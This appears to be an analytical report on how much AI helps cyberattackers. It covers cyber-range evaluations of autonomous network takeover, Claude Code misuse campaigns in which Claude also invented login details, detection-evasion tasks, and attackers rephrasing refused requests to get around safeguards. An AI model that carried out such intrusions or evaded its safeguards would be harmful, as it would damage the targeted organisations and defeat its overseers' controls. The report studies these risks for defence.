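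In June 2025, XBOW, a company that builds an automated hacking system, reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to report flaws, often for a reward. XBOW said its system found the flaws fully automatically, but its staff reviewed the reports before submitting them. It had submitted nearly 1,060 reports. Companies had fixed about 130 of the flaws by then and accepted about 300 more reports, while more than 200 were duplicates. The leaderboard partly rewards volume, so first place doesn't mean that XBOW's system was better at hacking than everyone ranked below it.

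Human review matters less to an attacker than to these companies. A false report wastes a software maintainer's time, so someone has to check each report before sending it. An attacker can try the flaw on the target, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm unless it raises an alarm.

But finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack. The attacker also needs a reliable way to exploit it, a target that runs the vulnerable software, and a way to get from that target to something valuable. An expert who can do the rest might gain a great deal from a tool like Big Sleep, while a novice would probably gain little from the discovery alone. Attackers gain nothing from a flaw that defenders find and fix first, as happened with SQLite.

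### Attacking whole networks

The AI Security Institute tests models on longer attacks using cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to complete many stages in sequence. Its range The Last Ones has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over a company's network, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

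Opus 4.6, one of the two models in RAND's retest, completed an average of 16 steps. So a model that could help solve all of RAND's challenges typically got only halfway through an attack on a simulated company. The challenges had become too easy to show which strong models were better, but solving them all did not mean that a model could take over a network.

The gap closed quickly. The AI Security Institute later found that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial systems, in 3 of 10.

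The designers of those ranges had planted weaknesses in them. The institute then built Zero Energy, a simulated research company with stronger security and no planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI's two Astra models solved it in every completed run (12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra), while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median time and cost were 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

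This is much stronger evidence of capability than a set of CTFs, because the models had to find a route that nobody had prepared. With 12 successes in 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy is probably above 78%. But all 12 runs were on the same network, so they are weaker evidence of how often the model would succeed on other networks.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also explains that a setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though no login details. The result is therefore better evidence about spreading through a network than about breaking into one. Zero Energy was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to navigate but also fewer ways in.

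The five hours it took to pass the test and the five months it took to build the range are times for different tasks, as Thesis9 points out, though some coverage contrasted them.

### Attacking real products

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, does part of its testing on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system and a mobile device, among other targets. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest tier.

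The difficulty tiers are predictions, and they don't match the results very well. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges but 30% of the "Medium" ones. The benchmark's contents also change. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported earlier that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or about 10%, whereas it solved 15% of the later set. Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable when both have attempted the same version.

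One database flaw let an attacker who could reach the server run commands on it, which would be directly useful in a real attack. Another flaw, in a browser component, was less useful because Irregular had turned off a protective layer that ordinary users have. Irregular concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This is compatible with the Zero Energy result, because a network can follow good security practice and still be easier to compromise than the best-protected products.

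### Which tests had active defenders

An active defender notices an attack and responds to it, for example by disconnecting a machine. Almost none of these tests had one.

| Test | What the AI faced | Active defenders |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's retest | Passive, vulnerable systems | No |
| The Last Ones | A weakly defended simulated network | No |
| Zero Energy | A simulated network with automated security controls | No |
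| Irregular's FrontierCyber | Current software and hardware | None reported |
| Irregular's evasion tasks | Existing security and monitoring tools | None reported |
| Attack-and-defence contests | Opponents who were also protecting their systems | Yes, AI agents |

Irregular's evasion tasks come closest to showing whether the newest models can avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although GPT-6 Astra was far ahead on FrontierCyber. This is limited evidence, since the whole suite containing these tasks has only 22 challenges, but it's a good reason not to assume that models are improving at stealth as fast as they are at breaking in.

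In the contests in the last row, from *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), agents attacked and defended at the same time. They earned defensive points for preventing intrusions and for keeping their own services available, since an agent could otherwise defend perfectly by shutting everything down. The format is promising, but an AI defender in a contest may behave very differently from a company's security team. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need active defenders, but acknowledge that such tests cost more and that their results depend on the defenders' skill.

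Tests of attack alone leave out the help AI can give defenders, which may arrive more slowly. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

A test range without defenders may be a fair approximation of an organisation with nobody watching its network. Martin also reports that models from four companies reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

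### Who can use the model

RAND's retest used publicly available models. The institute tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so its results don't reflect ordinary public use. OpenAI reserves its less restricted cyber models for approved users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes one such release to vetted defenders, shortly after OpenAI delayed Astra because of its hacking ability.

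In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These figures don't translate directly into a value for r. Attackers can rephrase a refused request and try again, so the safeguards are weaker than the refusal rate suggests. But a long attack requires the model to cooperate at every stage, and OpenAI can restrict suspicious-looking accounts.

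None of this works for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in mid-2026 that the best of them trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. So in the month RAND published its retest, attackers could already download a model with roughly similar skills on short tasks, whatever safeguards Claude had.

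GLM-5.2 was further behind on the longer ranges, where it matched Opus 4.5. The institute also cautions that open models may not repeat the more recent jumps in capability. If the same lag held, an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, would appear between about March and June 2027.

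## What real attacks and attack-cost estimates add

By the time RAND published its retest in June 2026, criminals and spies had already used Claude Code against real organisations. Real attacks include things most tests leave out, such as working defences and victims with something to lose. But researchers can't randomly assign AI to attackers, so they have to estimate what the attackers they observe using AI would have done without it.

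### Two campaigns that used Claude

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. The criminal used Claude at nearly every stage, from getting into networks to deciding how much to demand. Anthropic judged that attacks like these would otherwise have required a team.

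In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. It estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. Claude also invented some results, including login details that didn't work.

The share of the work done by AI does not directly measure uplift. If Claude replaced 80–90% of the labour people would otherwise have done, the same staff could have attacked five to ten times as many targets. The gain was probably smaller, because people had to build the system that directed Claude and check its findings.

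Several security researchers doubted the November report. Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other defenders use to look for the same intruders on their own networks. He also saw little new in the attackers' methods, which relied on existing hacking tools. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender said the claims lacked verifiable evidence. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get such reliable work out of a model that often frustrates other users. Daniel Card, another security researcher, called the report "marketing guff", and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would restrict open-source models.

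Anthropic has answered some of this. It first said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, acknowledged that building the attackers' system had taken a lot of human work. Anthropic also said it had notified victims and worked with the authorities. That lets investigators check its account but doesn't help outside researchers do so.

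The missing evidence is a good reason not to rely on the 80–90% figure, which only Anthropic can calculate. The objection that the techniques are not new is weaker, because it would still be a large gain if AI let the same people run old attacks against many more targets.

### What an AI company can see

AI companies base their threat reports mostly on the accounts they ban. Their analysts can often read what an attacker asked for, so these reports are some of the best public evidence of who uses AI and at which stages of an attack. Anthropic used MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, to sort 13,873 observations of malicious activity. According to GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks*, the company found attackers using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations.

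However, those observations came from 832 cases that Anthropic chose because it had enough detail to assess them. Someone who asked Claude a few questions and did the rest alone would be less likely to be included, so the sample probably overrepresents people who relied on AI heavily and may overstate how often attackers use AI in the later stages.

Each company also sees only part of what attackers do. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, points out that the most capable attackers may choose open-weight models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes attackers using different models at different points in an operation, so even a company that catches them may see only part of the operation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also presents its cases as the most notable it has found, not as typical ones.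 The reports may therefore miss the most capable attackers and exaggerate what an average attacker does with AI.

Anthropic's 2026 report also tries to measure uplift, which it defines as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it. Its analysts consider the speed, scale and depth of each operation. These are sensible factors, but the analysts still have to estimate the harm without AI themselves.

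A better comparison would follow groups that investigators already knew and measure how their pace changed after they adopted AI. Other things would change over the same period, but the estimate would start from an observed pace. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that all attackers are probably using AI in some way and have benefited from it. If he is right, few attackers without AI are left to compare them with, and the opportunity to make this comparison may be disappearing.

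Counting AI-enabled attacks doesn't show how much AI helps attackers, because the count can rise just because more attackers use AI. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate by the security company CrowdStrike that attacks by AI-enabled adversaries rose 89% from 2024 to 2025. If the total number of attacks stayed the same while the share by people using AI rose from 10% to 19%, the number of AI-enabled attacks would rise by 90%.

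Microsoft's 2025 *Digital Defense Report* gives click rates of 54% for AI-automated phishing emails and 12% for standard ones, in what looks like a controlled comparison. The same two figures appear in a 2024 experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues on 101 people, in which emails written by human experts also had a 54% click rate. The AI emails therefore did far better than generic emails but no better than the experts' emails, though they took much less human time to produce.

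### How the conclusions changed in 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) concluded that attackers were adding AI to their existing workflows rather than building new ones around it. OpenAI's February 2026 report still described AI as one tool among several. The case studies in the full version, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), were mainly scams and influence operations, so they help little in judging whether AI had changed hacking.

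Google's conclusions changed much more. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers were no longer using AI only to be more productive and had begun using malware that used AI while it ran. In May 2026, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attack code for a previously unknown flaw, the first such code that Google believed criminals had developed with AI.

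Google did not think the criminals had used Gemini, its own model. It could still find the code because its incident-response business, Mandiant, investigates break-ins whatever tools the attackers used. This gives Google a wider view than a company that sees only its own chatbot's accounts.

The evidence for AI's role was the style of the code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. This is good evidence that AI wrote the code but weaker evidence that AI found the flaw, and it doesn't show whether the criminals would have found the flaw without AI.

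Google made a stronger claim in its November 2026 report. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that watched for new software fixes, worked out which flaws they repaired and attacked systems without a human directing the intrusion. Data on the attackers' server suggested the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. The system combined leading commercial models with models running on the attackers' own machines, so no single AI company would have seen the whole operation.

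This makes Anthropic's 2025 account more plausible. Google's May report had also described a suspected China-linked group using AI agents against a Japanese technology firm, with signs of little human oversight. These were different operations, so they don't confirm the 80–90% figure or the identity of the group Anthropic accused, but they weaken the objection that real attackers couldn't get models to work with so little supervision.

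Some 2026 reports also concluded that AI had narrowed the gap between weak and strong attackers. CyberScoop summarised Anthropic's September report as finding that state hackers had lost their skill advantage over lone criminals. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) covered a similar warning from Google. These reports fit RAND's retest, but investigators seldom know how skilled an attacker was before using AI, so a sophisticated attack could come from a novice whom AI helped a lot or an expert whom it helped little.

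### Where AI could lower an attacker's costs

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed estimating how much AI lowers the cost of an attack, much as economists measure inflation by pricing a basket of typical goods.

The researchers used more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of other incidents, to identify typical attack chains for seven types of attack, including phishing and malware. They then looked for bottlenecks in these chains, the stages where attackers traditionally need the most time, effort or expertise, or struggle to repeat their work across many targets. With outside partners, they wrote 50 new challenges aimed at those stages. The final step combines the results into a "cost differential score" that gives more weight to common or critical attacks.

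The reason for concentrating on bottlenecks is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose an attack has four stages, and an attacker who reaches each one completes it with probability 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. The chance of completing the whole chain is:

0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.13, or 13%

| What AI changes | Chance of completing the chain |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| First stage rises from 0.9 to 1 | 14% |
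| Second stage rises from 0.2 to 0.4 | 26% |
| Second stage rises from 0.2 to 1 | 65% |

Perfecting a stage that succeeds with probability p multiplies the overall chance of success by 1/p. The first stage already succeeds 90% of the time, so AI could raise the overall chance by at most a ninth by improving it. The second succeeds only 20% of the time, so doubling its success rate would double the overall chance, and perfecting it would multiply the overall chance by 5.

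The cost of each attempt matters as well as the success rate, because attackers can try again. If each attempt costs $1,000 and succeeds 13% of the time, a successful attack costs about $7,700 on average. Doubling the success rate cuts that to about $3,900. If AI instead cut the cost of an attempt to $100 and left the success rate unchanged, a successful attack would cost about $770. A trial that measured only how many people finished would show no uplift in that case, even though a successful attack would cost a tenth as much.

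DeepMind tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on its 50 challenges, and the model solved 12. It solved 8 of the 10 easiest, 4 of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hardest. Its success rate was 40% for avoiding detection and related skills, 30% for developing malware, 11% for gathering information and 6% for exploiting flaws.

Rodriguez and colleagues published these results with a chart of where costs might fall, but they gave no overall cost score. That would require knowing what people spend on each stage with and without AI, and they tested no people. Solve rates are a poor substitute for that data. The researchers suggest that the model did relatively well at avoiding detection partly because those tasks took fewer steps, so this result doesn't mean AI would save attackers the most money at that stage.

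They also concluded that the model couldn't significantly assist high-impact attacks. But one of its main problems was simple mistakes in commands, which a skilled person could often correct in seconds. The model is far out of date, so the study is now useful mainly for its method.

### Turning benchmark scores into estimates of harm

Later risk models try to go all the way from test scores to money lost. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine of them, each for a different kind of attack. In simplified form, each one calculates:

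expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers first estimated each factor for a world with little or no AI, using past incidents and expert review. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular tasks in Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of hacking tests for AI. Finally, a computer simulation drew random values from the experts' ranges thousands of times to produce a range for total harm.

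Nine cybersecurity experts made the estimates for one attack type in a Delphi study, in which they gave figures, discussed their disagreements and then revised their figures. To cover all nine attack types, the researchers had LLMs play the part of experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

In the models, the AI of the time increased total harm for seven of the nine attack types. It did not consistently help weaker attackers more than stronger ones, or the reverse, and no single factor explained most of the increase. Novices may therefore not gain more from AI in every kind of attack, although these results come from judgement rather than observed attacks.

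The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success, so their judgement was least reliable on those quantities. This is unsurprising, because a benchmark can show that an AI solves a hard problem but not how many people will become criminals because of it. Disagreement also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, so the estimates were weakest for the most capable AI.

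These uncertainties multiply. Suppose experts' estimates of the three quantities could each be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction. The product could then be wrong by a factor of about 7 if the errors are independent, or 27 if they are all in the same direction, which could happen if the experts share a mistaken view of criminals.

The simulated experts gave probabilities close to people's, but lower estimates for quantities and narrower ranges. LLMs trained on similar text may share the same mistakes, so narrower ranges are not evidence of greater accuracy. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but argue that publishing them is worthwhile because it lets experts see exactly where they disagree.

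Human uplift studies could replace some of this guesswork. A trial like RAND's can measure how much AI changes the chance of success, and timing the participants gives some idea of how many attempts an attacker could make. It can't measure how many new attackers AI would attract or how much damage they would do. Those estimates would have to come from crime data and incident records, which are incomplete.

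### When defenders use AI too

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argues that there is no single answer to whether AI favours attackers or defenders. He reviewed arguments from decades of research and listed 44 ways AI might affect cyber conflict, some helping attackers and others defenders.

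Lohn also doubts that a single measure of the balance would be useful. The balance could refer to money spent, damage done, political influence or inconvenience, which do not necessarily rise and fall together. He notes that published estimates of the cost of offensive operations vary by a factor of a million. This is a serious problem for any framework that measures AI's effect by how much it lowers costs, unless the framework compares very similar attacks.

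Helping individual attackers may not increase overall harm. Uplift compares attackers with and without AI against the same defences, but those defences may be improving. Suppose attacks succeeded 13% of the time before either side had AI. Defenders then adopt AI, and attackers succeed 4% of the time without it and 10% with it. AI gives each attacker an uplift of 6 percentage points, but attacks succeed less often than before either side had it.

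Total harm also depends on the number of attacks. At the original 13% success rate, 1,000 attempts produced 130 successful attacks. If AI makes attacks so cheap that attackers try 3,000 times, a 10% success rate produces 300, more than twice as many, even though defenders stop a larger share of attempts.

*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems attack and repair the same software. Repair scores were higher in two of five non-public sets of tests, and attack scores were higher in the other three. Of 209 publicly known flaws, GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178, while the older GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 161 and repaired 175. The newer model was much better at attacking but barely better at repairing, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

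The two tasks also had different standards for success, so equal scores wouldn't mean that attackers and defenders were evenly matched. Blocking one attack didn't always make the software safe, because in 92 of 524 test intervals (about 18%), another attack worked after the AI defender had blocked the original one. Heldt and colleagues measured AI working alone, not how much it helped human attackers or defenders.

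Even a good fix gives attackers information. The system in Google's November report used published fixes to find weaknesses in software that people hadn't yet updated. Faster fixes help organisations that install them quickly, but can put others at greater risk. Otto reports that Google counted 22 previously unknown flaws under attack in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025. The increase might mean attackers were gaining an advantage, but defenders getting better at noticing attacks could also explain part of it.

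Other evidence from 2026 suggests that both attackers and defenders have become faster. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) describes an AI system that found 14,090 software flaws in two months, and intruders who began spreading through networks in under 30 minutes. Large companies can pay people to watch their systems around the clock, but Lohn notes that smaller organisations can't afford large security teams. AI could therefore reduce the harm to well-defended companies while increasing it for everyone who is slow to install fixes.
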